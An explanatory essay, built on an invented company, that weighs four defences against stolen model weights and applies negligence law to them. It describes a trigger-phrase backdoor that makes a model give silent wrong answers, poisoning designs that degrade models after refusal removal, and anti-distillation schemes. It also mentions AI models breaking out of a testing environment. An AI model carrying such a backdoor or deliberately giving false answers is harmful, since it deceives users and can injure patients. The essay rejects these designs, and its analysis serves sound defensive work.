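Bexmoor is an invented company that sells a language model to hospitals, insurers and pharmacies. Most of its customers send their questions to Bexmoor's servers, but 40 of them run a licensed copy on their own machines. Its security lead wants an active defence in case someone steals the weights, and brings the company's lawyer four proposals:

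- an announced lock that ties each copy to approved machines
- a beacon in the manual that sits beside the weights
- silent wrong answers from any stolen copy
- code, packed with the model's files, that wipes the disk of an unapproved machine

Bexmoor has good reason to plan for a theft. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that security assessors rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels. That suggests the two companies can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a technically advanced state. Bexmoor is much smaller and unlikely to do better.

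The lawyer asks the same five questions about each proposal:

1. Where does it act?
2. What happens when it misfires?
3. Is it a deterrent or a trap?
4. Which third parties can it reach?
5. What evidence must Bexmoor have before using it?

### The announced lock

Customers have agreed in writing to let the lock check their machines for approved hardware. The scrambled weights don't run on a thief's machine, and nothing else on it changes. Neither effect raises a serious problem under computer crime law.

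When the lock misfires, a paying customer cannot use the model. Misfires will be far more common than theft. If each of the 40 customers restarts the model once a week, and the lock wrongly refuses one restart in a thousand, Bexmoor can expect about two misfires a year.

The lock is a deterrent, because Bexmoor announces it and it only stops the model from working. People who unknowingly use a stolen copy lose something they had no right to use, so the third parties who matter most are customers whose legitimate copies the lock disables by mistake. Bexmoor therefore needs signed consent from each customer and test results showing how often the lock misfires. It does not need evidence of who the thief is, because the lock does nothing to anyone that would be justified only if they were guilty.

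Bexmoor still has to choose a type of lock. The lawyer rules out a design that makes the model slightly less accurate on the wrong hardware, since a user might not notice the errors. Bexmoor picks one that makes the model give the same fixed refusal to every question there.

### The beacon

Bexmoor's beacon is a link to an image on its own server, which records the address and time of each request. The lawyer struck out a more intrusive version, a program that would also have listed the files on the computer it ran on. *License to Hack?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell, advises companies to audit their honeypots and "canary tokens", another name for beacons, because anything that reaches beyond a company's own network still carries legal risk.

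A false alarm does little harm in itself. If an auditor opens the manual or a security scanner follows the link automatically, somebody at Bexmoor spends ten minutes finding out why. The danger is that Bexmoor might mistake another victim's address for the thief's.

The beacon is an alarm rather than a trap, and it deters only thieves who know about it. It can harm third parties only if Bexmoor wrongly accuses them. Before using it, Bexmoor needs a list of the addresses from which staff and customers normally open the manual. Bexmoor also needs a written rule to respond to an alert by phoning whoever runs the machine, and to do nothing more aggressive.

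### Silent wrong answers

The engineers propose a backdoor. Bexmoor's servers would add a secret phrase to every question, and the model would answer normally when the phrase was present. Without it, the model would give a plausible but wrong answer to one question in ten.

This defence acts wherever the copy is, including on machines Bexmoor knows nothing about. Of the four defences, only the wiping code could misfire more badly. If a software update dropped the phrase, every customer of Bexmoor's own service would start getting false answers with no error message. The defence works only while the person reading the answers doesn't notice they are false, so it is a trap if the answers could hurt somebody. It affects unknowing users, the patients they advise and, when it misfires, Bexmoor's customers. To justify it, Bexmoor would have to know that only thieves will use a stolen copy, and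 nobody can know that before the theft.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a narrower design for models that anyone can download. People can remove a model's refusals in minutes on a home computer by editing its weights. The training described in the paper makes this edit also leave the model unreliable on hazardous subjects, with no sign of which answers are wrong. An ordinary customer would never trigger this defence, which makes it much safer than Bexmoor's backdoor. But people often share models edited this way, so the person who gets a wrong answer may not have made the edit. Someone who follows false instructions about a dangerous chemical may also injure the neighbours.

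The engineers then suggest giving wrong answers only to suspected distillers. This at least happens on Bexmoor's own servers, but Bexmoor has to identify the distillers. The evidence is sometimes very good, as when Anthropic used information attached to requests to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. More often it is ambiguous. Many companies distil models with permission, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says this makes it particularly hard to act against hostile distillation without discouraging legitimate use.

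Research on these defences gives Bexmoor little help in protecting customers it wrongly suspects. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of a model's correct answers with plausible wrong ones. The harm to honest users grows in proportion to the share replaced. At the lowest setting, a pharmacist who asks 200 questions a day would get about ten false answers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of the answers instead. This seems much safer, but the paper assumes that a reliable detector has already identified the distillers, and it leaves the effect on wrongly flagged users to later work. A distiller who pays for a capable model to rewrite the answers can also undo much of the protection.

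*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats every account alike, so the provider does not have to decide which accounts are suspicious. A language model chooses its words partly at random. The method links those random choices across accounts, so that similar questions from different accounts get related answers. Each account sees exactly the same range of answers as it would without the defence. A distiller who combines answers from hundreds of accounts gets less varied material than it otherwise would, and student models trained on such answers did worse on mathematics and programming tests. The method does nothing about stolen weights, because the thief controls how a stolen copy makes its random choices.

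Bexmoor rejects the backdoor. Against distillers, it decides to test the linked sampling and to use limits that customers can see, such as usage caps and account suspensions. Distillers will notice these limits and open new accounts, which is the main argument for secrecy. Bexmoor still prefers visible limits because it can close an account when the evidence against it is strong, and it should not lie to the customer when the evidence is weak.

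### Code that wipes the host

The wiping code fails on where it acts, because it destroys data on a machine that Bexmoor has no permission to access. The lawyer finishes the assessment anyway, since the security lead will want to know whether a safer version exists.

The code could trigger by mistake when a hospital restores its licensed copy from a backup or a police investigator opens a recovered file. It is a trap even if Bexmoor announces it. The most obvious third party at risk is the owner of a hijacked machine, but anyone who depends on that machine is also at risk.

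Evidence is the hardest part. Even a contractor approved under the August 2026 memorandum has to identify its target on a standard form, and if an operation involves an American, the Justice Department must check whether the operation needs a court's permission. Bexmoor's code would choose its target without either check, perhaps years after an engineer wrote it, and couldn't stop once it had started.

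Bexmoor could not rely on the memorandum itself either, because it covers only approved contractors. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not settled how to pay or protect even those contractors.

Hitting back can also provoke a stronger attacker. Crowell recalls that when the FBI disrupted the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon, hackers in China responded with a flood of traffic and stopped only when they learned that their target was the FBI. Bexmoor would not deter such attackers as easily as the FBI did.

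### Working the Learned Hand formula

The best-known American test of whether someone has been careless comes from an accident in New York harbour. In January 1944 a tugboat crew who were moving barges accidentally let one loose, and it drifted away and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for having nobody on board. He compared three quantities:

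- *B*, the burden of taking the precaution
- *P*, the probability of the accident without it
- *L*, the loss if the accident happens

Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

*B < P × L*

The barge's owner lost on this point because keeping the attendant on board during working hours was a small burden in a busy wartime harbour. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use, which usually compares the cost of each extra precaution with the harm it would prevent. The economic version suits Bexmoor, which wants to know how much to spend to make a stolen copy fail visibly instead of silently.

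All of Bexmoor's figures are invented. It puts the chance of theft at 2% a year and the chance that a stolen copy reaches an unknowing user at 10%. It expects silent errors to cost third parties $50 million, because they continue until somebody notices them. A visible stop would cost $1 million, since people whose chatbot has died start looking for another the same day. The expected loss each year is:

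*silent errors: 0.02 × 0.10 × $50,000,000 = $100,000*

*visible stop: 0.02 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $2,000*

Making the copy fail visibly therefore prevents $98,000 of expected harm a year. Bexmoor would be negligent not to do it if it costs less than that, and adding a failure message takes an engineer a few days.

The 2% is the weakest figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that many governments back, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Mandiant has since described several extortion cases in which intruders took companies' models, but these are too few to give a rate, and victims often keep quiet. Fortunately the choice between the two designs does not depend on the rate:

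| Invented chance of theft per year | Expected loss from silent errors | Expected loss from a visible stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25,000 | $500 |
| 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $10,000 |

In every row, silent errors cost 50 times as much as a copy that won't run. The real gap is probably wider, because a thief who tests a copy and finds that it won't run is unlikely to sell it, so fewer than 10% of such copies would reach an unknowing user.

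The security lead fairly objects that a visible failure tells the thief to start looking for the clean version. Bexmoor's loss of secrecy is therefore part of the burden. Suppose wasting a rival's time would be worth $20 million, and the false answers have a 20% chance of doing so before the rival notices. The secrecy is then worth 0.02 × 0.20 × $20 million, or $80,000 a year, which is still less than $98,000. At 30%, it is worth $120,000, and the formula favours the silent design. Nobody at Bexmoor could say with confidence whether the right figure is 20% or 30%.

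By the same arithmetic, the lock needs more work. Bexmoor expects two misfires a year. If each stops a customer's business for two days at $100,000 a day, customers lose $400,000 a year, four times the expected loss from silent wrong answers. A 24-hour telephone line, with staff who can restore a model in about five hours, would cut the loss to roughly $40,000. Bexmoor should pay for the line if it costs less than about $360,000 a year.

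### Why the balance does not excuse intended harm

The Hand formula tests for negligence, where someone risks causing harm they don't want. It doesn't fit code that wipes a disk, because the code is meant to harm the disk. The owner of a hijacked server who sues for deliberate interference doesn't have to show that Bexmoor's precautions were poor, and Bexmoor can't defend itself by showing that its model was worth more than the server. Even the shipowner in *Vincent*, who had good reason to save the ship, had to pay for the damage to the dock.

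Letting a favourable total under the formula excuse deliberate damage would be unfair to people with little to lose. The formula adds everyone's gains and losses together, and a leading AI model may be worth billions of dollars. The developer could therefore justify wiping almost any computer in the world, while the medical school that lost ten years of research would get nothing.

Silent wrong answers are a harder case because Bexmoor would intend the answers to be false but would not want a patient to be harmed. A court might treat the injury as negligence, in which case the formula is relevant. It might also apply the rule on knowingly false statements that lead people to act dangerously, or award punitive damages for ignoring a known danger. Bexmoor therefore cannot assume that a favourable result under the formula would protect it.

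The calculation could even be used as evidence against the company. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after hearing that Ford's managers had put off inexpensive improvements to the Pinto's fuel tank to save money. A document in which Bexmoor weighs patients' injuries against a rival's lost time, and chooses the injuries, would look much the same to a jury. The lawyer still wants the security lead to do the calculation, but to use it to find precautions worth paying for, such as the failure message and the telephone line.

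### Preparing the lock and the beacon

Bexmoor approves the lock and the beacon. It first publishes a notice on its website, in its licence and in a text file beside the weights:

> Bexmoor models run only on approved machines. A copy on any other machine will refuse every question. Our manuals contain links that show us when and where someone opens them.

The notice leaves out how the lock works, which thieves would like to know and honest people don't need.

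The failure message is for the person at the screen, who may well be a nurse. It should tell them that the model has stopped, that Bexmoor has not approved this machine, and how to reach the telephone line. It should not accuse anyone of theft. Bexmoor cannot rely on this message alone, because a thief can replace the software around the model. The fixed refusal comes from the weights themselves, so the model still fails visibly without the message.

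Before release, engineers try to make the lock misfire. They replace a chip, restore a copy from a backup, set the clock wrong, disconnect the network, round the weights for cheaper hardware and fine-tune the model as a customer might. Then they restart the model many times. If *n* restarts all succeed, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 clean restarts, the rate could still be 1%, or about 20 misfires a year across Bexmoor's customers. It takes about 3,000 clean restarts to be confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

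A person should approve anything that would be hard to undo. The lock can automatically refuse to start on an unknown machine, since a phone call will fix a mistake. Only a named manager may stop a model that a customer is already using, or accuse a customer of theft. Someone with that authority must be on duty at all hours. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* describes intrusions in which attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. The campaign advises deciding in advance who can act in an emergency and requiring human approval for important decisions by AI tools.

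Bexmoor must also be able to switch each defence off. It can switch off the beacon by deleting the image and ignoring the requests. For the lock, two managers together can issue an emergency key that works on one machine for one week, so a thief who obtains it gains less than from a permanent master key. Bexmoor also keeps an unlocked copy offline in a safe in case the lock breaks. The backdoor would have failed this test because Bexmoor would have been unable to switch it off in a copy it could not locate.

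Each customer signs a separate clause in the contract that describes what the lock does and when, and commits Bexmoor to keeping existing records readable if the model stops. Bexmoor also agrees to answer the phone at any hour and to give notice before stopping a model over a dispute. Independent researchers can register so that Bexmoor does not mistake their tests for distillation.

The logs record each action a defence takes, including the machine, the version, the reason, who approved it and how it ended. Bexmoor keeps them where an intruder who reaches the weights cannot alter them. It also gives each customer's copy its own hidden mark, so it can tell whose copy has leaked, and keeps a list of the defences in each copy. Without that list, a company that finds a stolen copy in use might not know whether the copy is dangerous.

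### When a poisoned copy turns up

Suppose a poisoned copy gets out anyway. Before the lawyer's review, an engineer built one as an experiment and left it in a shared folder. Months later, a researcher tells Bexmoor that a cheap chatbot for clinics makes very odd mistakes about drug doses.

1. **Confirm it from outside.** Staff ask the chatbot, as any customer could, a few questions to which only the poisoned copy gives a particular wrong answer. They do not log in to its server.
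2. **Preserve the evidence.** Bexmoor saves its logs and the chatbot's replies, and investigators open suspect files only on an isolated machine.
3. **Warn the clinics and the chatbot's operator the same day.** Bexmoor explains which subjects the false answers concern and asks them to stop using the chatbot and check recent decisions.
4. **Contact the hosting company.** It can suspend the chatbot, which may be the only way to reach clinics that Bexmoor cannot identify.
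5. **Report the theft.** In the United States, the FBI asks companies to tell a local field office or its Internet Crime Complaint Center promptly.
6. **Publish a warning.** It gives the test questions and the wrong answers, so that anyone with a renamed copy can recognise it.

Warning people comes before identifying the thief, because a clinic needs to know about the doses whether or not its supplier is honest. American law also supports this. Under section 321 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who realises that their own act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if they had no reason to expect the risk when they acted. Staying silent to keep a defence secret would be a further wrong.

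The police may ask Bexmoor to keep quiet while they watch the server. Bexmoor could reasonably agree if the stolen copy merely refused questions. It should not agree while the copy is giving clinics false doses, though it can give the police a few hours to copy the server's data.

A private warning depends on each recipient passing it on. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, notified affected customers after criminals broke into its systems in October 2026. One of them, the workplace software company Notion, then warned its own customers. That worked because Fireworks knew its customers and Notion had an interest in telling the truth. The seller of a stolen chatbot has good reason to ignore a private warning, so Bexmoor has to warn the public as well. The published test questions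 are more useful than a fingerprint of the file, because the fingerprint changes as soon as anybody edits the weights.

Bexmoor could also offer the clinics temporary access to its genuine service. The clinics are more likely to stop using a dangerous chatbot if they have a replacement, and Bexmoor may learn where they bought the dangerous one.

Some reports are compulsory. Under EU data protection law, a company that loses personal data must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of finding out, and conversations stored beside the weights could easily contain patients' details. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the largest models to report a theft of weights if it results in death or injury. That law probably doesn't cover a small company like Bexmoor, but Bexmoor should check this before a theft happens, and also check the notice periods in its contracts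 and insurance.

If the stolen copy contains no false answers, the theft is less urgent for that copy's users. Bexmoor's first concern is then whether the thief also has the key. A new key protects future copies, but the old key will still unlock the stolen one.

Investigators also need tools that safeguards will not block, as happened when Hugging Face tried to analyse its break-in. *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Allens, suggests keeping a trusted model on the company's own machines for such emergencies. Bexmoor stores one with no lock, along with written instructions for safely opening a locked or poisoned file.

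### Signs that a defence is going wrong

Customers will report a lock that misfires, but a lack of complaints proves very little about quieter defences, so Bexmoor has to check those for errors itself. Every day it sends standard questions from a few ordinary accounts under employees' names and compares the answers with the clean model's. It also has a reviewer examine a random sample of the accounts that the distillation detector has flagged, without telling the reviewer what the detector found.

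| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Several customers' models stop soon after an update | The update changed something that the lock checks | Issue emergency keys and withdraw the update |
| The daily test answers get worse | The service has started to treat ordinary accounts as suspects | Turn the defence off for everyone until engineers find the fault |
| Many suspended customers win their appeals | The detector is flagging honest use, such as large overnight jobs | Restore the accounts and stop automatic suspensions |
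| Outside researchers measure worse results than Bexmoor does | Bexmoor has limited the researchers' accounts without knowing who they are | Contact them and correct the record |
| Beacon alerts arrive from dozens of networks at once | A security scanner is opening the link, or the manual is public | Check the scanner first, then search for the file |
| Staff keep issuing emergency keys | The lock is too strict for the way customers work | Loosen the check before someone leaks a key |
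| A practice theft does not set off the alarm | The defence has stopped working | Repair it, and find out when it last worked |

Bexmoor decides in advance when it will suspend a defence, because the people who built the defence will be slow to admit that it has failed. It suspends the defence after one misfire at a hospital, or three in a month anywhere else. The manager on duty can switch the defence off without asking the security lead, but needs the security lead and the lawyer to agree before switching it back on.
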